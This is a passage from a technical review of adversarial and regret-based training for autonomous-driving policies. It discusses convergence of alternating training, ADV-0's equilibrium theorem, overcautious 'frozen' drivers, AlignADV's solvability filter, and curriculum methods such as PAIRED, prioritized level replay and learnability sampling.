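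Alternating training can fail to find a stable solution even when one exists. Balcan and colleagues prove this for a linear classifier, which sorts data into two classes by weighing features, against an adversary that may shift every feature by a limited amount. For example, a feature might average +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a permitted shift of 2. If the classifier gives the feature a positive weight, the adversary shifts the averages to −1 and +1, and the retrained classifier flips the weight to negative. The adversary then shifts the other way, and the weight flips back. With enough such features and strong enough regularization, the classifier never converges, although an equilibrium exists in which it ignores every feature the adversary can reverse. Training did find a robust classifier when the classifier's own objective included the worst shift, so that each update accounted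 for the adversary's response.

### ADV-0's equilibrium theorem

Among driving methods, ADV-0 has the most explicit convergence claim. In the first version of *ADV-0*, Nie, Tang and colleagues (2026) state without conditions that the method's updates converge to a unique Nash equilibrium. In the latest version, retitled *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving*, the theorem assumes exact inner optimization and exact policy improvement, which makes it a much weaker claim about the software.

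The proof works with a function V that gives the return the driver can expect from each state. A rule turns any guess V into a new guess:

$$(\mathcal{T}V)(s)=\max_{a}\;\min_{q}\Big(R(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{Y\sim q}[V(s')]+\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\Big)$$

The driver picks an action a, the adversary picks a distribution q over trajectories Y, and s′ is the state that follows. As before, p is the traffic prior. The inner minimum has the closed form

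$$-\tau\log\mathbb{E}_{Y\sim p}\left[e^{-Q(Y)/\tau}\right],\qquad Q(Y)=R(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$$

which is a softened minimum. If no Q(Y) changes by more than some amount, the soft minimum does not change by more than that amount either, and the same is true of the maximum over a. Since V enters only after multiplication by γ, one application of the rule brings any two guesses closer by at least a factor of γ. Repeating it therefore leads to a single fixed V from any starting point. With γ = 0.99, the error halves at least every 69 applications.

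*Exact inner optimization* means that the adversary reaches its best distribution before each driver update. In practice, ADV-0 takes a few preference-learning steps, using imperfect estimates of the driver's return. *Exact policy improvement* means that the new driver is at least as good as the old one in every state. But a neural network uses the same parameters for all states, so improving its response to a cut-in can worsen its response to a car behind. The driver also learns from a finite, noisy batch of drives.

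Small errors can also accumulate. If each application of the rule adds an error of up to ε, the theorem guarantees only that the final error is at most ε/(1−γ). At γ = 0.99, an error of one point per application allows a final error of up to 100 points, while ADV-0's drivers typically earn returns of about 40 to 50. The method may do far better than this bound, but nothing in the theorem implies that it will.

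A more basic problem would remain even with exact updates, because the rule above makes the driver commit to one action and lets the adversary answer it. In the motorway game, with an even prior and τ = 0.5, either move gives the driver −0.66 under the rule, including the adversary's penalty. At the equilibrium of the penalized game, both players randomize evenly and the driver gets 0. If the driver brakes, the adversary's best reply is to close from behind 98% of the time, but the driver would then gain by holding its speed, so the pair that the rule selects is not an equilibrium.

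It is an equilibrium of a different game, in which the adversary sees each action before replying. ADV-0's traffic cannot do this because it commits to a whole trajectory before the drive begins. The driver's updates also differ: in the training loop it maximizes its return against a frozen adversary, whereas in the proof it improves its worst-case value, counting the adversary's reply to each action. In the motorway game, exact updates against a frozen adversary produce the same four-step cycle as before, except that the adversary now makes its preferred move 98% of the time instead of always.

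ADV-0 may still settle in practice, because its networks take small steps and its adversary is tied to the traffic prior. Those two conditions produced the inward spiral.

### Cycling, forgetting and dominance

Alternating training can fail in at least three ways that need different remedies, though researchers often attribute all of these problems to "instability".

In *cycling*, the players keep returning to earlier strategies. In *forgetting*, the driver loses its answer to an earlier attack because the adversary has stopped using it. The motorway driver has to forget because no fixed move answers both threats. If a driver can see the threat, it could keep both answers, so forgetting is a failure of training. Mixing in older attacks or ordinary episodes may be enough to prevent it. In *dominance*, one player becomes so strong that the other has little to learn from. If every action ends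 in a crash, the driver's gradient contains little information about which action was better.

The driver's learning curve does not reliably distinguish equilibrium from domination, cycling or forgetting. A driver dominated by its adversary has a flat curve, much like one at equilibrium, and averaging over several random seeds can flatten a cycle. A better check is to save both players at intervals and test every saved driver against every saved adversary. If the driver is forgetting, its latest version does worse against old adversaries than the versions that trained against them. If training is cycling, the saved adversaries also return to earlier attacks, and late drivers are no better overall than early ones.

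Driving researchers do not seem to have published such a plot for a driver and its traffic, and their papers usually use "convergence" in a different sense. In *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026), it means bringing the crash rate down to a threshold, which the paper's method does in 564,274 training steps, 1.68 times as fast as a plain adversarial baseline. *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (2026), which trains a driver for unprotected left turns, presents convergence toward a robust policy as a benefit of alternation itself, because the driver keeps meeting new attacks. However, the motorway driver never improves, even though it also keeps meeting new attacks.

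Evidence on forgetting is limited. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) reports that its training curriculum alleviates forgetting, but also that drivers tend to do best against the generator they trained with. Nie and colleagues tested drivers against the starting version of ADV-0's adversary, before any preference learning. Drivers that had trained against the evolving adversary earned an average return of 44.6, compared with 41.0 for drivers that had trained only against the starting version, so they had not forgotten how to handle the first opponent. However, this test covers only one earlier adversary and none of the versions in between.

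Dominance is better documented. Zhai, Luo and colleagues point out in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint* (2022) that a powerful adversary is easier to learn than a stable controller when the system is hard to stabilize. Driving is probably similar, because the adversary needs only one way to cause a crash and the driver has to avoid them all. ADV-0's drivers did worse when the sampling temperature was close to zero, which meant they always met the attack with the lowest estimated return. Nie and colleagues suggest that the adversary overwhelmed the driver early in training, although they infer this from final performance.

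### Averaging past opponents in vehicle control

An early study, *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* by Ma, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, tested both averaging and a milder adversary on a simulated car. The driver had to keep or change lanes for up to ten seconds on a straight three-lane road with no other traffic. The adversary disturbed the car's steering and acceleration by up to 20% of their maximum values.

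The study compared RARL's alternation with *neural fictitious self-play*, which gives each player two networks. One learns a best response to the opponent's average behaviour, and the other learns to imitate the player's own past behaviour, so that the opponent has an average to train against. The study ran each method with a zero-sum adversary reward and with a partly cooperative one, which gave the adversary a bonus of 3 for keeping its steering disturbance below the maximum and another 3 for doing the same with acceleration. Against a weak driver, almost any disturbance does damage, so the adversary can do damage and still collect the bonus. As the driver improves, the adversary has to give up some of the bonus to keep doing damage. The study also trained a fifth driver without an adversary.

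Ma and colleagues then froze each driver and trained a fresh adversary against it. The driver trained without an adversary began with a high reward and no collisions, but its performance dropped rapidly as the new adversary improved. The driver trained with fictitious self-play and the partly cooperative reward had no collisions throughout. It also had no collisions in another test, where random disturbances became increasingly concentrated near the limit.

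Most drivers trained with the other combinations of methods were both less efficient and less safe than the driver trained without an adversary. This held across all the tests, which included a car with slower steering and cars with different axle distances. Ma and colleagues reported that under zero-sum training, some drivers became too cautious, some failed early and never recovered, and others overfitted to an adversary that always used its maximum disturbance. Averaging alone did not fix these problems, since fictitious self-play with a zero-sum adversary also performed poorly.

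The evidence is thin by current standards. The study trained one network per method, five in all, so a lucky random start could explain some of the differences. The test with a fresh adversary also used the driver's latest best-response network rather than the network that imitates its average, but fictitious play's theoretical guarantees apply only to the average. The result is therefore hard to attribute to equilibrium-finding. The milder adversary, or the steadier training from facing an average opponent, may have mattered more.

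### Anticipating the adversary's reply

In *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2022) questioned whether a Nash equilibrium is the right target. Engineers finish a driving agent before it is tested in the world. A *Stackelberg game*, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower then responds, has the same order. Pinto and colleagues could treat the order as irrelevant because max-min and min-max gave the same return in their setting. Huang and colleagues argue that this equality generally fails when neural networks represent the players.

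Their driver takes the adversary's reply into account when it updates. If r(θ) is the adversary's best response to the driver's parameters θ, the driver follows the total derivative of its return J:

$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta}=\frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta}+\frac{dr}{d\theta}\,\frac{\partial J}{\partial\psi}$$

Ordinary training uses only the first term on the right, which treats the adversary's parameters ψ as fixed. The second term accounts for how the adversary will react. In the penalized motorway game with τ = 0.5, the adversary's best response is y = −2x, and the total derivative is y − 2(x + 0.5y) = −2x. With a step size of 0.1, the driver moves 20% closer to the equilibrium at every step, whatever the value of y, so the circling disappears.

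The method needs second derivatives, and computing them for a neural network takes time proportional to the square of the number of parameters. It is guaranteed to converge only locally, and only under regularity conditions.

Huang and colleagues also softened the adversary. It maximizes

$$\alpha\,(-\text{driver's return})+(1-\alpha)\,(\text{best possible return})$$

where a separately trained driver estimates the best possible return in the same traffic. At α = 1, the game is zero-sum. At α = 0.5, which the driving experiment used, the adversary gains nothing from traffic in which even the best driver does as badly as the one in training.

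In the driving test, a highway merge, the driver had to leave a ramp before it ended while the adversary controlled how aggressively a car in the middle lane accelerated. Huang and colleagues trained five drivers per method from different random seeds and evaluated each over 48 episodes. With the zero-sum adversary, training collapsed after about 20 iterations. The adversary learned to block the lane before the driver could enter it, so the driver ran into the end of the ramp, and its reward stayed at the lowest possible level for the rest of training. Drivers trained with the new method learned to enter the middle lane and continue straight to the leftmost one. They also earned more reward than the other drivers in tests that varied the other car's aggressiveness from 0 to 10.

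The zero-sum method in this comparison used a different adversary objective and update rule, and its adversary made three updates for every one by the driver. Huang and colleagues did compare update rules under the same objective, and theirs gave steadier training, but that test used a simulated lunar lander with delayed controls. The merging result therefore supports the method as a whole but does not show that the improvement came from anticipating the adversary's reply.

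The blocked lane also shows why convergence is not enough. The zero-sum players had reached a Nash equilibrium, since the driver could not do better while the lane was blocked and the adversary could not do more harm, but the driver had never learned to merge.

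## Unavoidable crashes and drivers that become too cautious

An adversary with few limits tends to create traffic situations like the blocked lane in Huang and colleagues' merging scenario, because an unavoidable crash is the surest way to lower the driver's return. The driver may then learn nothing useful, or may learn to avoid traffic altogether.

### When every action ends in a crash

A driver improves by comparing actions. Many reinforcement learning algorithms do this by following the *policy gradient*:

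$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\Big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\big(Q(s,a)-b(s)\big)\Big]$$

Here Q(s,a) is the driver's expected return after taking action a in state s, and b(s) is a baseline, usually an estimate of the average return from that state. Actions with expected returns above the baseline become more likely. If every action leads to the same crash, Q(s,a) − b(s) is the same for all of them. The gradient is then zero, because the action probabilities must sum to one and cannot all rise or fall together.

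A finite batch of unavoidable crashes still produces an update, but the update is pure noise. Suppose the driver brakes half the time and gets a return of 10 whether it brakes or not, while the baseline is 30 because the scene looked ordinary until the attack. If the driver happens to brake in seven of ten such episodes, the update makes braking less likely, even though braking made no difference to the return. Liu and Feng found the same defect in uneventful samples.

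*From Attacks to Curricula* argues that when a crash is unavoidable, the return is a large penalty whatever the driver does, so the useful gradient disappears and the driver becomes overly conservative. The argument has two gaps. First, if the reward also counts progress, the driver can get a higher return by covering a few extra metres before the impact, so it learns to drive faster. Second, a zero gradient would not change the driver's behaviour, so it does not explain why the driver becomes more cautious.

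Caution needs a further condition, which is that the driver cannot tell a doomed episode from an ordinary one until it is too late. Take the left turn again, with a 50-metre route and a waiting line at 20 metres. In a share p of episodes, the adversary hits any driver that crosses the line, and the crash costs C points. A driver that never crosses collects 20. Leaving out the discount, a driver that always crosses averages

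$$50\,(1-p)+(20-C)\,p$$

which is better than 20 only if p is below 30/(30+C). With a crash penalty of 1, as in CAT's reward, crossing pays until 97% of the episodes are doomed. With a penalty of 10 the limit is 75%, and with a penalty of 100 it is 23%. (If the adversary can also hit a waiting car, waiting loses some of its appeal.) So the reward matters as much as the adversary does, and an experiment with a small crash penalty is a lenient test of whether adversarial training makes drivers timid. Engineers who want the reward to reflect what a real crash costs would choose a large one.

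### Recognising a frozen driver

A driver *freezes* when it stops or keeps waiting even though a safe way forward exists. The term comes from the "freezing robot problem", in which a robot in a crowd judges every path too risky and stands still. *Driving in Dense Traffic with Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2019) applies it to a car merging into a dense lane, where no gap is large enough until another driver makes room. According to the paper, even perfect predictions of the other cars' paths would not solve this, because cars affect one another and the merging car has to get another driver to let it in.

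In CAT, ADV-0 and AlignADV (the method in *From Attacks to Curricula*), the attacking car follows a fixed path and never gives way. A driver trained against such cars has little chance to learn that edging forward can open a gap, so it might learn a habit of waiting even if every attack left it a way out. The main results for these three methods don't test whether this happens.

Route completion reveals extreme cases of freezing, which crash rate does not, but it combines two kinds of failure. A driver that finishes 80 of 100 routes and crashes halfway along the other 20 has a route completion of 90%, the same as a driver that never crashes but stops 90% of the way along every route. Reporting the distance lost to crashes separately from the distance lost to stopping would distinguish the two drivers.

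Average speed and time spent stopped also help reveal excessive caution, but only when compared with another driver's results in the same scenes, because cars stop for ordinary reasons such as red lights. The most direct measure is probably the number of refused gaps, which a competent human would take but the tested driver does not. All of these should be measured in ordinary traffic, where the driver can't be waiting because of an attack.

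Waiting that looks overcautious can be harmless. *Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) describes a network that learned in simulation to keep as large a safety margin as it could. In sparse traffic, where another gap would soon follow, the network often waited a little longer after the system had predicted that it was safe to go. In dense traffic, it was more likely to move as soon as an opportunity appeared. A frozen driver would instead wait longest in dense traffic.

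### Retraining the generator to leave a way out

AlignADV tries to remove the hopeless attacks at the source. Like CAT and ADV-0, it starts from DenseTNT's 32 proposals. Its stated goal adds one condition to the usual adversary's problem:

$$\min_{\psi}\;\mathbb{E}\big[J(\pi_\theta,\phi')\big]\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \max_{\pi}J(\pi,\phi')\ge\delta$$

The attacked scene is φ′, and δ is a minimum acceptable return. The adversary may hurt the current driver as much as it can, as long as some possible driver would get through the scene safely.

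Searching over all possible drivers is infeasible, so AlignADV uses a single rule-based expert instead. The expert drives each attacked scene in the simulator. It has the exact future positions of every other car for a limited time ahead, projects its own path with a simple motion model, and checks whether its outline will overlap another car's. It brakes hard for a threat from the front or the side. It accelerates if a car is closing from behind and the road ahead is clear. AlignADV counts a trajectory as solvable if the expert avoids a crash and completes at least 85% of the route, so the expert cannot pass a scene by just parking.

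AlignADV uses these labels to build pairs for direct preference optimization, which ADV-0 also uses to train its generator. It pairs a solvable trajectory with an unsolvable one from the same scene and trains the generator to prefer the solvable one. Scenes in which all 32 candidates are solvable produce no pairs. If none are solvable, AlignADV prefers one trajectory over another when it lets the expert complete more of its route, by more than two percentage points.

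ADV-0 uses preferences to make its generator more harmful as the driver improves, whereas AlignADV uses them to make the generator fairer. AlignADV does this only once, before the driver starts training. It then selects new candidates that are likely to cause a crash, using a crash-probability rule like CAT's. The preference tuning makes the generator unlikely to propose an unsolvable attack, but doesn't rule one out.

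Retraining reduced the number of unsolvable trajectories from 606 to 20, which raised the solvable share from 96.05% to 99.87%. Those percentages fit a total of 15,360 trajectories, or 32 for each of the study's 480 Waymo scenes. The count therefore seems to include scenes that supplied the preference pairs, which makes it weaker evidence of how the generator performs on roads outside its training data.

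Only 4% of the candidates were unsolvable to begin with, a small share for a problem that is supposed to make training collapse. But selection favours trajectories that hit the driver, and unsolvable candidates are presumably overrepresented among those.

*From Attacks to Curricula* measures how dangerous the attacks were by *time-to-collision*, the number of seconds until two vehicles would collide if neither changed its motion. The average minimum barely changed, from 0.582 seconds before retraining to 0.577 after. Removing the unsolvable attacks could hardly have changed this average. Even if all 606 had a minimum of zero, the other 96% would have averaged only 0.606 seconds. But the comparison does rule out a general loss of danger. The preference pairs reward any trajectory that the expert survives, including a harmless one, so retraining could have made the generator's attacks milder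 overall, but it evidently did not. The candidates also stayed about as varied as before, with an average distance of 2.71 metres between them instead of 2.77.

### A judge that knows the future

The expert steers only to follow its lane, so it fails scenes in which swerving would have avoided a crash. This does little harm, since the generator loses only some attacks that were difficult but avoidable.

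Its knowledge of the future is a more serious problem, although this is hard to see from the formal definition. In a single scene, the other cars follow fixed paths. If any sequence of actions avoids the crash, some policy produces that sequence, even if only by luck, so the scene counts as solvable. The problem appears when two scenes look the same until it is too late to avoid a crash.

In the motorway game, for example, the expert knows whether a car is about to cut in or close from behind, so it passes both scenes. A driver that must choose its action before it can tell which will happen fails one of them. Both scenes are labelled "solvable", but if they are equally common, the driver faces a crash that is in practice unavoidable half the time. AlignADV's label therefore means that a driver with foreknowledge could have avoided the crash, which is a weaker claim than saying that a good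 driver could have.

A stricter test of whether a crash was avoidable would use an expert that sees only what the driver sees and cannot react until the other car has begun to do something unusual. That expert would need to drive very well, or the test would reject scenes that are merely difficult. *From Attacks to Curricula* proposes replacing the expert with an ensemble of more advanced ones. That might add the missing swerves, but the problem of foresight would remain unless the new experts also lost their access to the future. Regret, the gap between the best achievable return and the driver's, could serve as another filter because it is zero when nobody could have avoided the crash. However, it too depends on a good estimate of the best achievable return.

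### What solvable attacks did for the driver

The study trained drivers on plain log replay, on CAT's attacks, and on attacks from the retrained generator, choosing the training scenes at random in each case. It tested them on 98 held-out scenes with and without attacks:

| Training traffic | Crash rate, normal traffic | Route completion, normal traffic | Crash rate, under attack | Route completion, under attack |
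|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log replay | 18.65% ± 2.70 | 73.69% ± 1.99 | 40.31% ± 1.49 | 65.77% ± 1.05 |
| CAT's attacks | 15.95% ± 1.30 | 75.73% ± 1.53 | 35.77% ± 1.95 | 67.68% ± 2.39 |
| Solvable attacks | 14.79% ± 2.57 | 77.84% ± 1.14 | 33.27% ± 1.34 | 70.10% ± 1.54 |

Solvable attacks give better results than CAT's in all four columns, but the evidence is stronger for some columns than for others. In normal traffic, the crash rates differ by 1.16 percentage points, or about one scene in the test set, which is smaller than the spread of either result. The improvements in route completion, and in crash rate under attack, are larger than the spread of the solvable-attack results and somewhat easier to believe.

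Solvable attacks also seemed to speed up training. Drivers trained on them needed 692,842 steps to bring their crash rate in normal traffic below 16%, 27% fewer than the 950,002 needed by drivers trained on CAT's attacks. But the CAT-trained drivers finished with a crash rate of 15.95%, so a slightly different threshold could have changed the 27% figure substantially. Under attack, where the threshold was 36%, drivers trained on solvable attacks needed only 5.8% fewer steps.

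### Other ways to limit the adversary

Limiting the attacking car to physically plausible behaviour would not replace a test of solvability, which checks whether the driver has any way to avoid the crash. A car can pull out of a blind spot and hit the driver from behind without breaking any law of physics, and the manoeuvre may even be fairly likely under a traffic prior.

FREA, a 2024 method by Chen, Lei and colleagues, restricts the adversary to behaviour within an estimated feasible region to leave the driver room to escape. Its success depends heavily on that estimate, just as AlignADV's depends on its expert. *From Attacks to Curricula* criticizes such methods for training in closed loop without building into the generator a signal of which situations the driver can resolve.

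Another option is to limit how often the adversary acts. *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* does this in a method named CARRL, but its adversary falsifies the driver's observations instead of steering traffic. These observations describe the driver's own motion and that of the six nearest vehicles. At each step, the adversary decides whether to attack and what acceleration to try to provoke, and a budget caps the number of attacks per episode. The reasoning is that real danger occurs in only a few moments, and that disturbing the driver at every step would teach it to be unnecessarily cautious for the whole journey.

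CARRL also drops the zero-sum reward. Its adversary earns 1 for a safety-critical failure, such as a collision, and 0 otherwise. The driver earns its speed as a fraction of the maximum, minus 1 for a failure. This makes the game *general-sum*, meaning that one player's gain need not equal the other's loss. The adversary has no reason to use its budget to slow the driver down, and a driver that stands still earns nothing.

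*Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* argues that a zero-sum adversary wastes effort on disturbances that don't matter for safety. ADV-0 draws the opposite conclusion about the adversary's objective, because its drivers crashed more after training against a collision-only adversary. Both could be right, because ADV-0 studies cars that block the road and *Sparse Threats* studies false readings. For traffic, the evidence from ADV-0 is more relevant.

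CARRL stores attacked and undisturbed experience in separate memories and trains on both, so that the driver stays used to ordinary conditions. It also limits how much a false reading can change the driver's choice of action, as measured by KL divergence. At the default traffic density and attack strength, drivers collided in 3.67% of episodes, a reduction of 46.1%, which implies about 6.8% for the comparison method. A driver that stayed stopped would also rarely collide, but CARRL's drivers had the highest success rate as well, by at least 26.5% across traffic densities. The budget, the general-sum reward and the changes to the driver's training all contributed to these results, so they do not show the effect of the budget alone.

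Like the previous method, IGCARL, by Fan and colleagues, gives the driver and the adversary different goals and constraints and disturbs observations, not traffic, though its attacks are continuous. Both methods are a poor guide to unavoidable crashes because, if the real traffic is ordinary, a driver that distrusted the false reading could still get through. An adversary that steers a car needs only one late swerve to make a crash unavoidable, so limiting the number of attacked steps would not keep crashes avoidable.

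### Learning from near misses

In *Breaking through safety performance stagnation in autonomous vehicles with dense learning* (Nature Communications, 2026), Feng, Zhu and colleagues approached the problem through the training data. Henry Liu, who directs the University of Michigan's Mcity test facility, calls the difficulty that prompted the work the "seesaw problem" (University of Michigan Engineering, *Self-driving cars*, 2026). Engineers find a weakness and train on variations of it, and later another side of the same weakness appears, or a new one does. This resembles the forgetting and cycling of alternating training, although here engineers choose the new scenarios, so it can happen without a learning adversary.

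The Michigan researchers found that training works better with both crashes and near misses than with crashes alone. Near misses are also much easier to collect, since they occurred about a thousand times as often as crashes in the researchers' simulated tests. The university reports a 90% improvement in the vehicle's safety performance at Mcity but doesn't give the underlying crash rates, so the figure is little help in judging how safe the vehicle became.

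A near miss is known to be solvable because a vehicle has just got through it using only what it could observe at the time, so no expert with knowledge of the future has to certify it. The Michigan account does not state this advantage explicitly. However, a driver's own near misses cover only scenarios it can already survive at least some of the time. Crashes are still needed to show the limits of its ability, and some of them will be unavoidable.

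*From Attacks to Curricula* cites this study for the claim that training on unsolvable scenarios severely reduces task completion and efficiency in normal traffic.

### How often drivers actually become timid

AlignADV's own comparison does not show that unfiltered attacks make drivers too cautious. Drivers trained on CAT's attacks, which had no solvability filter, completed slightly more of their routes in normal traffic than drivers trained on log replay. Nie and colleagues likewise found that route completion rose when they trained drivers with ADV-0. If unfiltered attacks reliably made drivers freeze, route completion should have fallen in both studies.

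This evidence is limited. A driver that crashes less also gets further on average, which can hide the distance it loses to hesitation. These adversaries were also partly constrained, since they drew their attacks from a model of human driving and only about 4% of AlignADV's original candidates were unsolvable. The clearest failures in the literature came from cruder opponents, such as Huang and colleagues' lane-blocking car and Ma and colleagues' disturbances to steering and acceleration.

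ADV-0 also provides some evidence of a drawback, because existing planners lost some efficiency when Nie and colleagues used it to fine-tune them. One possible explanation is that a driver trained from scratch starts out unsafe and slow to reach its goal, so learning to avoid crashes improves both safety and progress. A planner that already drives competently has less room to improve its progress, so any added caution would slow it down.

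## Choosing scenarios by regret instead of by damage

AlignADV keeps the adversary's goal and tries to remove the scenes that no driver could survive, whereas *unsupervised environment design* changes the goal. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) formalized it as a game between a learning agent, here the driver, and a *teacher* that chooses the training scenarios. The teacher's reward is the driver's regret, the gap between the best achievable return and the driver's own.

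Three invented scenarios show the difference:

| Scenario | Best achievable return | Driver's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked junction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Busy junction | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| Quiet junction | 50 | 48 | 2 |

Regret is the gap between the best achievable return in a scenario and the driver's actual return. A teacher that maximizes regret picks a busy junction over a blocked one, where there is nothing to learn, whereas an adversary that minimizes the driver's return picks the blocked one. The driver still maximizes its return, because it cannot influence the best achievable return, so only the choice of scenarios changes.

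The framework also covers teachers with other objectives. A teacher that receives the same reward for every scenario picks scenarios at random. This is *domain randomization*, the usual baseline in these experiments.

### What an equilibrium would guarantee

Writing φ for a scenario and J(π,φ) for the return of driver π in it, the objective is

$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_{\phi}\;\Big[\max_{\pi'}J(\pi',\phi)-J(\pi,\phi)\Big]$$

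If the driver and the teacher reach a Nash equilibrium, the driver has a *minimax-regret* policy, meaning that no other policy has a smaller worst-case regret. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) adds that such a policy solves every solvable scenario, provided that a single policy can solve them all and that "solving" is well enough defined.

The guarantee requires that training reaches an equilibrium and that the teacher maximizes true regret. Alternating updates may never reach an equilibrium, and nobody can compute true regret for realistic driving.

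The objective itself is also a problem, because it takes the best policy separately for each scenario and so compares the driver with one that knows which scenario it is in. In the motorway game, such a driver always gets +1. A driver that cannot tell the two dangers apart can guarantee only 0, so it has a permanent regret of 1. If the driver could still reduce its regret from 0.5 to 0 at some roundabout, the teacher would never choose the roundabout, because the motorway has higher regret.

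*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) identified this kind of stagnation and confirmed it in experiments. Once regret is as low as it can go in the worst scenarios, the teacher keeps sampling them even if the driver could improve in others. The paper's algorithm, ReMiDi, continues training the driver on those other scenarios while keeping the minimax-regret guarantee.

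### Estimating regret without a perfect driver

Dennis and colleagues' PAIRED algorithm trains a second driver, the *antagonist*. Both drivers attempt each scenario, and the antagonist's return serves as an estimate of the best achievable return. Both get 0 at the blocked junction, so the teacher gets no reward for choosing it. As the driver masters simple scenarios, the teacher has to find harder ones in which the antagonist still does better, which produces a curriculum.

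The accuracy of the estimate depends on how well the antagonist performs. If the antagonist scores 12 at the busy junction, PAIRED estimates the regret there as 2 instead of 40. The teacher is also hard to train. Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* that the teacher typically has its own reinforcement learning problem to solve, with rare rewards and a long delay between a design choice and its result.

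*Prioritized level replay* (PLR) needs no trained teacher. It samples scenarios (called "levels" in this literature) at random, scores them by estimated regret and replays those with high scores. It also replays scenarios that have not come up for a while, since their scores were computed with an older version of the driver. In a stricter version, the driver learns only from replayed scenarios and attempts new ones just to score them. Jiang and colleagues proved the minimax-regret result for this version, so discarding the training data from new scenarios gives a stronger guarantee. *REPAIRED* combines PLR with PAIRED's teacher. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) treats all these methods as one design, with a generator that makes scenarios and a curator that selects which to replay.

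PLR usually relies on one of two scores. Both use the driver's value network V, which predicts the remaining return from the current observation o:

$$\text{PVL}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\max\Big(\sum_{k=t}^{T}(\gamma\lambda)^{k-t}\delta_k,\;0\Big),\qquad \text{MaxMC}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\big(R_{\max}-V(o_t)\big)$$

*Positive value loss* (PVL) averages how much better an episode went than the network predicted at each step, counting steps where it went worse as zero. The surprise δ at each step is the reward plus the discounted new prediction, minus the old prediction, and λ sets how quickly later surprises lose weight. *Maximum Monte Carlo* (MaxMC) compares the network's predictions with R_max, the highest return the driver has had in that scenario.

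Both scores can be zero when regret is high, and MaxMC can be positive when the driver has little left to learn. In the following examples, the whole return arrives at the end of an episode and is not discounted. If the driver has always scored 10 at the busy junction and its network correctly predicts 10, the return never exceeds the prediction, so PVL and MaxMC are both zero even though the regret is 40. If the driver's best result at the quiet junction is 50 but the network wrongly predicts 30, MaxMC is 20, although the driver has almost nothing left to learn there.

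MaxMC has another problem when rewards arrive throughout the drive, because it subtracts the predicted *remaining* return from the return of the *whole* episode. On a 50-metre route with one point per metre, a perfect driver travelling at steady speed with perfect predictions would score about 25, even though its regret is zero.

### Editing scenarios that already work

Random sampling becomes inefficient when scenarios have many parameters, because very few combinations are both difficult and solvable. Parker-Holder and colleagues' method, ACCEL, therefore makes small changes to scenarios that have already scored well:

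```
fill part of a buffer with randomly generated scenarios
repeat:
    either  generate a new scenario and score it, without training
            keep it if the estimated regret is high enough
    or      replay a scenario from the buffer and train the driver
            make a small edit to that scenario
            score the edited version, without training
            keep it if the estimated regret is high enough
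```

The method assumes that a slightly edited scenario has about the same regret as the original. The experiments used simulated walkers and grid mazes, where an edit adds or removes a block or moves the goal. In unfamiliar test mazes, agents trained with ACCEL had an aggregate success rate close to 100%, compared with less than 80% for PLR. Regret may change more abruptly in traffic, where starting an oncoming car a few metres closer can turn a near miss into a crash that nobody could avoid.

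### What the estimates reward in practice

In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) tested whether the scores find useful scenarios. Their main test bed was JaxNav, in which simulated robots use laser readings to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. They took the best agent trained with PLR and MaxMC and collected 2,500 maps, spread evenly across success rates from 0 to 100%. They ran the agent again on every map and compared the scores with its success rates.

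MaxMC scores did not correlate with how much the agent could still learn from a map, and correlated slightly with how often the agent already succeeded on it. PVL did a little better but was so noisy that mastered maps often scored as high as useful ones. Much of the training therefore went into maps the agent had already mastered. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that poor value predictions are the cause, since an agent that sees only part of its surroundings cannot easily predict its return.

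Another test suggests that the problem is the estimates of regret, not regret itself. The researchers ran a version of their own method that ranked only maps known to be solvable, by failure rate, which comes close to ranking by true regret. It was the only method to match their proposed method in both single-robot evaluations. The same ranking performed poorly when unsolvable maps were included, because their 100% failure rate put them at the top.

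Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) also find that current regret estimates miss challenging scenarios. In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, they propose a new estimate, Maximised Negative Advantage, which outperformed the existing ones in their experiments.

### Learnability

Rutherford and colleagues' alternative drops regret in favour of *learnability*. If the driver succeeds in a scenario with probability p, its learnability is

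$$p\,(1-p)$$

The reasoning behind p(1 − p) is that p is the chance of a successful attempt to learn from, while 1 − p is the room left for improvement. The product equals the variance of a success-or-failure outcome and peaks at 0.25, when the driver succeeds half the time.

Suppose success at any of the three junctions is worth 50 points and failure 0. The driver's returns of 0, 10 and 48 then correspond to success rates of 0, 0.2 and 0.96, which give learnability scores of 0, 0.16 and 0.0384. The busy junction ranks first again, and this ranking doesn't require an estimate of the best achievable return.

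For solvable scenarios with this kind of reward, regret as a share of the maximum return is 1 − p, so learnability is that share multiplied by the success rate. Multiplying by the success rate gives unsolvable scenarios a learnability of zero, but it does the same to solvable scenarios in which the driver has never succeeded, even though their regret is the highest possible. A driver trained on learnability alone has to master easier scenarios until it begins to succeed occasionally in these.

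Rutherford and colleagues' algorithm, *Sampling for Learnability*, runs the current driver on thousands of random scenarios (5,000 by default), keeps the 1,000 with the highest learnability and mixes them with random ones for training. By default, it repeats the search every 50 training rounds. Across four test domains, none of them road driving, its agents did better than PLR's in the worst fraction of randomly sampled solvable scenarios. The search requires a fast simulator, and the learnability formula suits only tasks with a clear success or failure. Later papers by other researchers, including *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026), also use the score.

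### Curricula for simulated driving

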